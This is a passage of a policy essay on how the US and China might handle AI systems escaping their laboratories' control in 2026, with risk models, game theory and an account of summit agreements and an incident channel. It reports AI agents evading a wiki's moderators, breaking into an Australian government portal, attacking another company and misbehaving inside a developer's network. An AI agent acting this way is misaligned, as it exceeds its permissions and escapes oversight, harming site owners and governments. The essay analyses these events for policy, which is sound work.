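But victims can usually do less than the operator. OpenAI's agents also turned a German website, DseWiki, into a message board. Fortune (2026) reported that when the site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, an agent posted a workaround on a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI looked at the site. Researchers who studied the episode inferred that OpenAI's staff had found out and shut the agents down. An American hospital would be in a similar position to those moderators until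 someone reached the laboratory responsible.

If the laboratory was in California, a phone call might be enough, because the company would probably want to stop the system too. If it refused, officials would have to go to court or improvise, as they did with export law in June. Beijing may have clearer powers over a laboratory in Shenzhen. China's Cybersecurity Law, for example, lets the central government restrict network traffic in an area during a serious security incident. A Chinese laboratory might therefore go offline faster than an American one, if Beijing knew about the problem and wanted to act. Washington could only ask Beijing to step in, and if Beijing did nothing, Washington would have to choose between blocking traffic from China, which would not stop copies elsewhere, and attacking the laboratory.

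Investigators would also want the laboratory's logs, which could show which machines the system had reached and which passwords it had stolen. An American court can order a Californian company to hand them over. To get logs from a company in Shenzhen, American prosecutors would have to rely on a legal assistance agreement from 2000 that lets China refuse requests on security grounds. Delay could do lasting damage to the investigation. *Signals in the Noise* explains that an escaped system can be traced to its laboratory at first, but becomes harder to trace once it has its own computers.

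American defenders can sometimes get the weights of a Chinese model more easily than those of an American one. Many leading Chinese models have open weights, so if one escaped, defenders could download a copy and study it that day. But they would need OpenAI's permission to study an unreleased research model like the one that led the July attack.

The break-in at Australian government servers gives some idea of how soon Washington would learn of a foreign accident. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines broke into a government portal, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). The portal held data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the agent did not reach anyone's medical records. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley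 and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the suspected breaches in mid-August and notified Medicare on 10 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the only notice was an email to a generic government inbox. OpenAI apologised and said it had wanted to give a full account first.

The notice came 84 days after the breach. OpenAI did not know about the breach for roughly the first 58 days, so it could not have told even Washington during that time. For the other 26 or so, OpenAI knew of a suspected breach while the government of a close ally did not. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, told SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* that people were "relying on the goodwill of OpenAI to tell us what's happening". If the breach involved a Shenzhen company, Americans would be relying on that company's goodwill in the same way, and probably on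 Beijing's as well. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents. The channel could shorten the delay once a laboratory knows of an accident.

### Mistaking an accident for an attack

If the commands to attack American hospitals came from Shenzhen, American officials would have good reason to suspect Beijing, because Chinese state-sponsored groups have already used AI to break into foreign networks. Had the system escaped in California, officials might at first suspect criminals or foreign hackers, but not their own government.

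Suppose officials believe that nine in ten intrusions of this kind from Chinese computers are deliberate. They then find evidence, such as confused messages between AI agents, that is three times as likely if the intrusion was an accident as if it was an attack. The odds of an attack fall from 9:1 to 3:1, so officials would still think an attack 75 per cent likely. A Chinese statement that a laboratory had lost control would not help much, since a government that had ordered an attack might say the same. Access to the logs would be more persuasive.

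*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that satellites and forensic methods would trace a nuclear attack to the country responsible, but that AI might change this. It also warns that using AI in hostile acts short of open war could turn a minor crisis into a major one. CNAS's *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* (2022) says that weapon systems on high alert could mistake a routine incident for an attack and respond automatically. American and Chinese nuclear forces still required a human decision at the time, but some shipboard defences did not.

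A case from the spring of 2026 shows how close a false report can bring the United States and China to a clash. According to a CNN investigation, an American military analyst used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts about a Chinese ship, and the resulting report wrongly said that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were in the air and troops were preparing to board when a closer review found the mistake. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation on AI* (Feng, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, and *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* (Campbell, 2026), on the American site Engadget, both cover the investigation. The error was an ordinary malfunction, not a loss of control, and human checking caught it just in time. During a real and continuing attack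 on hospitals, officials would have less time to check.

The same confusion could make an American accident more dangerous than a Chinese one. If the system from California attacked hospitals in China, Beijing would have to decide whether Washington had sent it, and its response could harm Americans.

The strong reading therefore fails even if the system and its victims are the same. The daily damage may be equal, but Washington would usually have a better chance of stopping a system from California than one from abroad, and less reason to mistake it for an act of war.

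### Adding up the risks

The earlier example of ten identical laboratories did not show how much each country's rules could achieve. Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that laboratory *i* loses control of a dangerous system in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ)

The symbol ∏ means that the terms after it, which are each laboratory's chance of getting through the year safely, are multiplied together.

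Suppose, for illustration, that there are five such laboratories, three American and two Chinese, and that each has a 2 per cent chance of failing each year. Strict safety rules would lower a laboratory's chance to 0.5 per cent.

| Who adopts strict rules | Calculation | At least one loss in a year | At least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 − 0.98⁵ | 9.6% | 64% |
| The three American laboratories | 1 − 0.995³ × 0.98² | 5.4% | 43% |
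| The two Chinese laboratories | 1 − 0.98³ × 0.995² | 6.8% | 51% |
| All five | 1 − 0.995⁵ | 2.5% | 22% |

In this example, American rules alone cut the yearly risk by more than two-fifths, so they help even if China does nothing. But they are not enough, because even if the three American laboratories were perfectly safe, the two Chinese ones would leave a risk of 4 per cent.

The table assumes that American rules have no effect on Chinese laboratories, which may be wrong. Developers might move to a country with looser rules, or a rival might take more risks to catch up. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that many researchers favour international agreements partly because they expect safety to be neglected when states compete. In the example, any rise in the Chinese laboratories' risk would reduce the benefit of the American rules, and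 a rise from 2 per cent to about 4.2 per cent at each laboratory would cancel it entirely.

These are chances of losing control, not of serious harm. Suppose people stop half of the American losses before they do serious harm, but only a fifth of the Chinese ones. A Chinese laboratory would then contribute a 1.6 per cent risk of serious harm, and an equally careful American one 1 per cent. The total would be about 6.1 per cent a year, and American rules would cut it by just over a third, to 3.9 per cent.

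### Weakest links, sums and best efforts

Economists call something a *public good* if no one can be excluded from its benefits and one person's use leaves no less for others. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), from Oxford University, Concordia AI in Beijing and several other institutions, apply the idea to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. They argue that laboratories and governments may spend too little on safety because each pays the full cost of its own precautions but shares the benefit with everyone, including rivals who spend nothing.

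How serious this is depends on how individual efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three rules. Everyone's protection depends on the total effort under the *sum* rule, the smallest effort under the *weakest-link* rule, and the largest effort under the *best-shot* or best-effort rule. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates these with a city's defences. A single wall's strength may depend on the combined work of all its builders. If the wall is uneven, its lowest point matters most, and if there are several walls, only the highest matters.

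Hirshleifer found that shortfalls in effort tend to be mildest under the weakest-link rule and worst under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, someone who neglects the lowest part of a wall exposes himself as well as his neighbours, whereas under the best-shot rule he can leave the work to a neighbour he expects to build a high wall. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same pattern in experiments. This is mildly encouraging about AI, but Varian shows that the reliability of a weakest-link system depends on the participant who benefits least from safety relative to its cost. If participants differ in this ratio, adding more of them makes the system less reliable.

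For similar laboratories, the sum rule is more accurate than the weakest-link rule. Five risks of 2 per cent add up to 10 per cent, which is nearly the 9.6 per cent in the table, and an improvement at any laboratory helps about as much as an equal improvement at another. Writers often describe preventing AI accidents as a weakest-link problem, which fits better if one laboratory is much more careless than the rest. If that laboratory has a 10 per cent chance of failure and four others have 0.5 per cent each, the total risk is 11.8 per cent. Making the four careful laboratories perfect would reduce the total only to 10 per cent, whereas bringing the careless one down to 2 per cent would reduce it to 3.9 per cent.

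Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, uses the term "weaker-link" for cases between those where the outcome depends on everyone's total effort and those where it depends only on the least effort anyone makes. Preventing a loss of AI control seems to be such a case. The careless laboratory could be in either the United States or China, since published safety grades vary about as much among American companies as between the two countries.

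Much of defence follows the best-shot rule. If one laboratory finds a way to detect escaped agents, everyone can use it. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Installing security fixes is closer to the sum rule, because each repaired machine is one fewer that a rogue system can use. Within a single hospital's network, the weakest link matters again, because one forgotten computer may let an intruder in. The United States can therefore achieve a lot in defensive research without China's help, but no amount of that research would stop a laboratory from being careless.

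Varian's analysis also suggests that acting first may help. If one participant in a weakest-link system openly sets its level of effort before the others, they should all settle on the highest level that the least willing participant would accept. By this reasoning, visible American safety rules might encourage similar Chinese ones, but only up to the level Beijing thought worthwhile. The result assumes that each side can see what the other is doing, and safety work inside a laboratory is hard to see from abroad.

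Blomquist and colleagues have doubts about the public-good approach too. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and governments that create most of the risk may feel less responsible for it. They also advise against spending years on an international agreement for something one laboratory could do by itself.

### When the least cautious decides

Even a careful, well-meaning laboratory can make a serious mistake. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom could take some risky step alone. Each member estimates whether the step would do more good than harm. If it would do more harm, one member who wrongly judges it beneficial is enough to bring that harm about, and a larger group is more likely to include such a member. The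 researchers call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

If each of *N* members has a chance *p* of wrongly approving the step, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

This has the same form as the formula for laboratory failures, but here *p* is the chance of an honest misjudgement. Suppose the step is harmful by an amount equal to the typical error in people's estimates, or more exactly one standard deviation of a normal distribution. One member would then approve it about 16 per cent of the time. With four members, the chance that somebody does is about 50 per cent:

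1 − 0.84⁴ ≈ 0.50

The step might be a test of a powerful model with its safeguards off. A laboratory that refused to run it would protect the world only if every other capable laboratory refused too. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position discuss their evidence, defer to the group or require a higher estimated benefit before acting. In one version of their model, the best policy for each of four members is to act only if their estimate of the benefit is larger than the typical error in such estimates. The members can follow this rule without talking to one another, but the calculation assumes that all four follow it.

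The model also assumes that the value of the step doesn't depend on who takes it. American and Chinese officials would often reject that assumption, because each government would rather have a powerful system itself than see its rival have one. The curse therefore explains mistakes about a shared danger, such as an uncontrollable system, better than it explains disputes over who should hold a controllable one.

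*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, points out that Bostrom and colleagues admit history does not clearly favour their advice. Someone who acts against the majority may be right. Waiting for agreement makes more sense before an irreversible step than before, say, publishing a report on an accident. Requiring agreement also lets one overly pessimistic member block something useful. Bostrom and colleagues give UN Security Council vetoes as an example, and an AI treaty that needed every country's consent would have the same weakness.

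### Failures with a common cause

All these formulas treat laboratories as independent, but Anthropic and Meta have had accidents involving the same outside tester. Laboratories also hire from one another, copy published methods and use the same software. In early 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. A flaw in one company's model or method could therefore appear at several other companies in both countries.

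The incidents disclosed in July and August 2026 may make laboratories look more closely linked than they are. OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search its own records, so the disclosures were more clustered than the failures themselves.

A small change to the five-laboratory example shows the effect of a common cause. Each laboratory still has a 2 per cent chance of failure a year, but half of that risk now comes from a shared flaw that would affect all five at once.

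| | Independent failures | Half the risk from a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| At least one laboratory loses control | 9.6% | 5.9% |
| Two or more do | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| All five do | About 3 in a billion | About 1 in 100 |

The formula that assumes independence therefore overstates the chance of at least one loss but greatly understates the chance of several at once, which could be much harder to handle. Both governments might be looking for escaped systems while each suspected the other. If the AI that Americans used for defence had the same flaw, the best defender might fail as well.

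Shared methods also spread improvements. If American rules led to a safer training method and Chinese laboratories copied it, the rules could lower the risk in both countries. However, governments may withhold safety methods that also make AI more capable, a problem that Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox".

### Unequal laboratories and a clear leader

If only one laboratory had a system able to do great harm, the risk in the example would fall from 9.6 per cent to 2 per cent a year, and nearly all of it would depend on that laboratory and the government that regulated it. The country of origin would then matter a great deal for policy, because other governments' rules could do little to reduce the risk until their own laboratories caught up.

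A lead of a few months has a much smaller effect. If the three American laboratories had dangerous systems from January and the two Chinese ones from May, the risk in the first year would be 8.4 per cent instead of 9.6 per cent, and it would return to 9.6 per cent from the second year. A short lead would reduce the risk substantially only if the leading laboratories used the time to find precautions that others then adopted, or to strengthen defences before more laboratories could have an accident.

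A lead may also give a country influence. In May 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that it was "of utmost importance" to stay ahead of China and that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was in the lead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). A leading country could also gain enough from safety research to pay for it alone, even if others used the results for free. Economists call such participants a *privileged group*, and Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might fill this role in AI safety. Acting alone works for discoveries, but a leading country can't take precautions inside someone else's laboratory. If the weakest link is abroad, it may have to help the weaker participant directly, as the United States did when it paid to improve the security of Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

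## The case for cooperating with China, and what has been agreed

If a loss of AI control in either country could hurt both, each government benefits when the other is careful. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks about AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. According to the United States, they also agreed that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI. These agreements do not require either government to make its laboratories safer, and only some of them concern loss of control.

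### Why a rival's caution is worth having

Suppose each country would lose 3 units, in money, time or advantage, by imposing strict safety rules on its own laboratories. One country's rules would also reduce the expected harm to both countries by 2 units each, because an accident in either place could hurt both. The table gives each country's net gain compared with having no rules in either country.

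| | China adopts the rules | China does not |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States adopts the rules** | US +1, China +1 | US −1, China +2 |
| **The United States does not** | US +2, China −1 | US 0, China 0 |

Both countries are better off if both adopt the rules than if neither does, but each does better still if only the other adopts them. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. An agreement could solve it if each government could tell whether the other was complying.

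If the rules cost 1 unit, each government should adopt them in its own interest, even without an agreement. If they cost 5, even a perfectly kept agreement would leave both countries worse off. A formal agreement is most useful for precautions between these extremes, which cost too much for one country to take alone but are worth taking together.

Rivalry weakens this reasoning but does not defeat it. Suppose each country gains one unit when both adopt the rules, and Washington counts every unit China gains as half a unit lost to the United States. Washington would then value that outcome at 0.5, which is still better than nothing. It would reject the bargain as worthless only if it minded China's gains as much as it valued its own.

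In a January 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman sorted possible futures by three uncertainties: whether AI progress leads to superintelligence or levels off, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is really racing for the frontier. Washington needs Beijing's help with safety most if progress continues and breakthroughs are easy to copy, because Chinese laboratories would then soon have equally dangerous systems.

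Helping a rival with safety has risks. Bucknall and colleagues ask whether joint research would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give the other side a chance to do harm. They consider shared protocols a suitable subject for such research. A rule about who may stop a dangerous test, for example, doesn't make a model more capable.

Tests of dangerous abilities are harder to share. A laboratory could use the ExploitGym tasks, for example, to train an agent to hack better. Two governments could avoid this problem by keeping the tasks secret and comparing only how they run their tests and which results would make them halt a project.

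### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a senior director of the National Security Council and an acting State Department envoy led the American side, and the foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese side. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest.

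On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese government's summary of the meeting made the same point. The statement did not provide for inspections or define human control, so it left open how much an AI system could shape the information a president relies on.

The Lima statement concerns what the two states allow their own AI systems to do, not misuse by third parties. It relates to passive loss of control, because a government that let an AI system order a nuclear launch could not take the decision back. But it does not apply to a laboratory whose agents escape during a test.

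The Geneva talks did not continue after the US administration changed in January 2025. Asia Society notes that by mid-2026 the Lima statement was still the only concrete understanding about AI between the two countries.

### The Beijing summit, May 2026

During Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in mid-May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Bessent was talking about misuse by terrorists or criminals, not about a model escaping from its own laboratory.

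Chinese officials described the outcome differently. In the Chinese foreign ministry's official summary, *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), Wang listed agreed exchanges on subjects from military relations to tourism but did not mention AI. Four days later, on 19 May, ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments. His statement, as reported by China's state news agency Xinhua in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), does not mention a protocol or non-state actors.

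Misuse was an easy place to start because neither government had to admit that its own laboratories might fail. Before the summit, Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi summit in Beijing should make shared AI risks a priority* urged Washington to seek common ground on keeping AI from helping people obtain biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It recommended starting with a shared understanding of the dangers rather than negotiating specific outcomes.

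Even so, Bessent's wording raised a difficulty that the two governments have not publicly resolved. Many of the best Chinese models have open weights, so criminal groups can already get them. A protocol that kept the most powerful models from non-state actors would require Beijing to restrict open-weight releases, which have helped Chinese companies win users around the world.

Semafor reported that opinion in Washington on the talks did not divide neatly by party. Andy Kim, a Democratic senator and former diplomat, was open to them but wanted to see the details. Some sceptics thought a dialogue could backfire.

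### The Washington summit and the incident channel

By September, after the summer's escapes, American officials were speaking of dangers to both countries. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* that Washington was willing to discuss them at talks with China the following weekend. Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that these would be the first official talks devoted entirely to AI since Trump returned to office.

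On 20 September, in Manhattan, Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials. It would let each government tell the other about AI incidents that threatened national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

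Xi's state visit to Washington followed from 23 to 25 September. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" (super intelligence), with the next exchange due by November. They had also agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

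The Chinese text, published in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), closely matches the American one. Both include a dialogue on risks and benefits, a next round in November and an incident channel that "will" be set up. The clearest difference is the name used for the technology. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to speak of "super intelligence", but Xinhua still wrote "artificial intelligence".

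Both texts are broad enough to cover loss of control, but neither uses the term. In Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Wang Yi said of the same summit that the leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. By his account, they were still mainly addressing harm that people do deliberately.

The channel's usefulness depends on what counts as an incident. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define the word. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The international rules for disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents at least give governments a test for when to report.

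In the known cases, OpenAI's agents attacked another American company, a different OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal, and the Chinese agent ROME misbehaved inside its developer's network. If the channel had covered only threats to the other country's national security, officials could reasonably have reported none of the three. Under a wider definition, each government would have received useful warning of how such systems fail, but might also have learned what the other's companies were testing.

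An early message could do more than help with the clean-up. Take the earlier example in which American officials believe that nine in ten intrusions from Chinese computers are deliberate. Suppose Beijing is 20 times as likely to send an unprompted warning about an accident as about an attack it has ordered. Such a warning would lower the odds of an attack from 9:1 to 9:20, and so the probability from 90 per cent to about 31 per cent:

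9 ÷ (9 + 20) ≈ 0.31

If Beijing sent a message only after Americans had complained, it would be much weaker evidence that Beijing had not ordered the attack, because a government that had ordered it might send the same message. The channel could therefore help prevent the misunderstanding that makes a foreign accident dangerous, but mainly if officials use it before they are sure of the facts. Officials would also need prompt reports from their own companies. OpenAI took weeks to tell the Australian government about a breach, and a hotline between capitals would not have shortened that delay.

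The administration also set limits on where the talks could lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) said the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum might matter as much as the AI channel if one side mistook an accident for an attack.

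### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare their methods of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". These subjects bear more directly on loss of control than anything in the May announcements.

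The same speech, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development. Exchanging testing methods also does not oblige anyone to use them or to hold back a model that fails.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to always remain under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence", as well as on farm products and energy. The Chinese account presents these as each leader's remarks, not as an agreement about AI.

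BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) went further, reporting an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. It did not list any, and Xinhua's account contains none. Euronews' headline on the day of the meeting, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), gave a very different impression. The joint guardrails therefore seem to be more an intention than a set of rules.

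Bessent made the most specific claim the next day. In an interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule against launching a major military operation without human involvement.

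A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would break the first version of the rule but perhaps not the second. Either version would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covers only nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's report of the meeting does not mention such an agreement, and Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

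Like the Lima statement, the reported agreement is about the states' own conduct. Keeping a human involved could reduce the chance that a faulty system starts a war, including one over an accident mistaken for an attack. It would not make an accident like the escape of OpenAI's agents less likely, because those agents were not making military decisions when they escaped.

### How Chinese officials speak about control

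Xi has used nearly the same words at both recent meetings. In Washington on 24 September, he said the two countries should "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control", as quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The phrase fits the shared-vulnerability argument because it applies to AI from any country and does not depend on anyone having bad intentions.

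However, "control" has a wider meaning in Chinese policy than in most Western writing on AI safety. Officials have long asked for technology that is "secure and controllable", which can mean that China does not depend on foreign suppliers or that the state can govern what the technology does. Xi's words could reflect worry about runaway systems, but they could also reflect a concern mainly with political order.

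China's technical documents are less ambiguous about loss of control. In September 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists among future risks the possibility that AI could acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans. The second version, published a year later, added the prevention of loss of control to its guiding principles. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for frontier developers that sets "red lines" a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that should give early warning. None of these documents is legally binding, and they are better evidence of what Chinese experts worry about than of what companies do.

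The warnings have since appeared in more political publications. In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, stated that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Because the party uses *Qiushi* to explain its thinking to officials, the essay makes the subject safer for them to raise, though it does not commit the government to anything.

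In China, supporters of cooperation often appeal to self-interest. A commentator quoted in China Daily compared talks on AI to the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow worked together to reduce nuclear risks while competing fiercely. The commentator called this kind of cooperation "responsible self-protection" and listed suitable subjects, including cybercrime, attacks by non-state actors, crisis communication and model testing. Most of the list concerns misuse, but testing and crisis communication would also help with a loss of control.

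### Arms control and the problem of cheating

Opponents of arms control for AI argue that a careful country would keep its promises while its rival broke them in secret. The Soviet Union secretly broke the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no system of inspections. The anthrax that killed people in Sverdlovsk in 1979 came from a military programme that violated the treaty.

AI could be even harder to monitor than nuclear missiles. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether chips are running a translation service or training a dangerous agent. A person can also carry a model's weights out of a building on a small drive. Thorough inspections could expose valuable secrets. Large data centres are easier to find, so governments could probably verify a limit on very large training runs more easily than a promise to test models carefully.

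The earlier table helps show the value of verification. By adopting strict rules, the United States gains 1 unit if China does the same and loses 1 if China cheats. Assuming China would adopt no rules without an agreement, an agreement is worth making only if China is more than 50 per cent likely to keep it.

Now suppose that Americans could detect cheating after a tenth of the agreement's term and then drop their own rules. If costs and benefits build up evenly, China's cheating would cost the United States only 0.1 units, and the bargain would be worth trying if China were more than about 9 per cent likely to comply:

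0.1 ÷ (1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.09

An agreement can be worthwhile with imperfect verification, but the verification has to detect cheating before the cheating does serious damage. Verification might be too slow if a few months of secret work could give one side a decisive advantage.

China's record gives some support to the doubts about compliance. In September 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that their governments would not steal commercial secrets by hacking. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a time, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

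A channel can also fail when the two governments need it most. In August 2022 China suspended military talks on safety at sea because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. The talks did not resume until 2024. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, nevertheless take those maritime talks as a model for AI. They find that the two countries can sustain such a dialogue when they meet regularly, keep the subject narrow and each see some practical value in it. The maritime talks did resume, but the Geneva talks on AI show that a change of government in Washington can end a dialogue, just as a quarrel over Taiwan can.

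The objections to arms control also apply only weakly to what the two governments have agreed so far. Neither has accepted a limit on its models, chips or research. If China never reported an incident, the United States would be little worse off, except for any false confidence it had placed in the channel. Beall's proposal to Congress, a narrow dialogue about guardrails that each side could verify, would require more. Some Chinese scholars also think a sweeping agreement is unrealistic and prefer small steps such as joint exercises and shared definitions.

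### When a shared interest is not enough

Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, accepts that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe. But she told ABC News that both have also declared how much AI matters to their global competition, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together." Her objection applies even if neither side cheats or misunderstands the danger. The two governments could agree on every number in the table and still end up without rules.

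The strength of this objection depends on what the governments are asked to do. Delaying a model that could win a military advantage would be a large sacrifice, and asking for it raises exactly the problem Kreps describes. Warning the other side about an escaped system requires a much smaller sacrifice, and the sender also benefits if the warning prevents a military crisis. In 2026 the two governments have agreed to talk and to notify each other, but they have not agreed to delay any models, which fits her account.

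Even small steps are difficult if each government thinks the danger comes mainly from the other. The Associated Press found this pattern in a September report, which ABC News republished as *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Washington had accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of American models, and Beijing had accused the United States of trying to build a monopoly by suppressing Chinese companies.

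Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay that slowing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China, but also that the United States should slow China's progress and keep its restrictions on advanced chips. China's foreign ministry responded by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Chinese officials who see these proposals together have some reason to suspect that safety is a pretext for containment.

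American officials have reasons for suspicion too. In the interview after Shenzhen, Bessent called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. Three days before Trump and Xi met there, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. The meeting still went ahead, which is modest evidence that Washington can hold talks without softening its other policies, and that Beijing will discuss AI risk without getting better chips in return.

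Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible but that the leaders did not need one. She said they only had to "create political space by acknowledging AI poses risks to both countries." They have done roughly that. R. David Edelman, who has taken part in unofficial talks on AI and national security between American and Chinese experts, says in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that those talks rest on mutual interest rather than trust. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could make the channel more useful by agreeing on what counts as an incident.

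## The case for acting alone: slowing down, staying ahead or deterring

Besides talking with China, the United States could respond to the danger that someone will lose control of an AI system by slowing down its own laboratories, getting far enough ahead to have time for caution, or threatening to disable any rival project that looked too dangerous. None of these policies needs Beijing's agreement, but each rests on an assumption that the shared-vulnerability argument does not establish. Slowing down helps only if it does not let a less careful developer take the lead. A lead is useful only if the leader uses it to work on safety, and a threat of sabotage only if governments can recognise a dangerous project and stop it without starting a war.

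### Slowing down at home

American laboratories run most of the strongest systems and had the worst known accident of 2026, so Washington could substantially reduce the danger to Americans by regulating its own companies. Many of those companies' employees want it to have that option. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives. The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026).

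The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown as part of an international effort, but they did not call for slowing down immediately. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. By early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had gone further. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes him as writing that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

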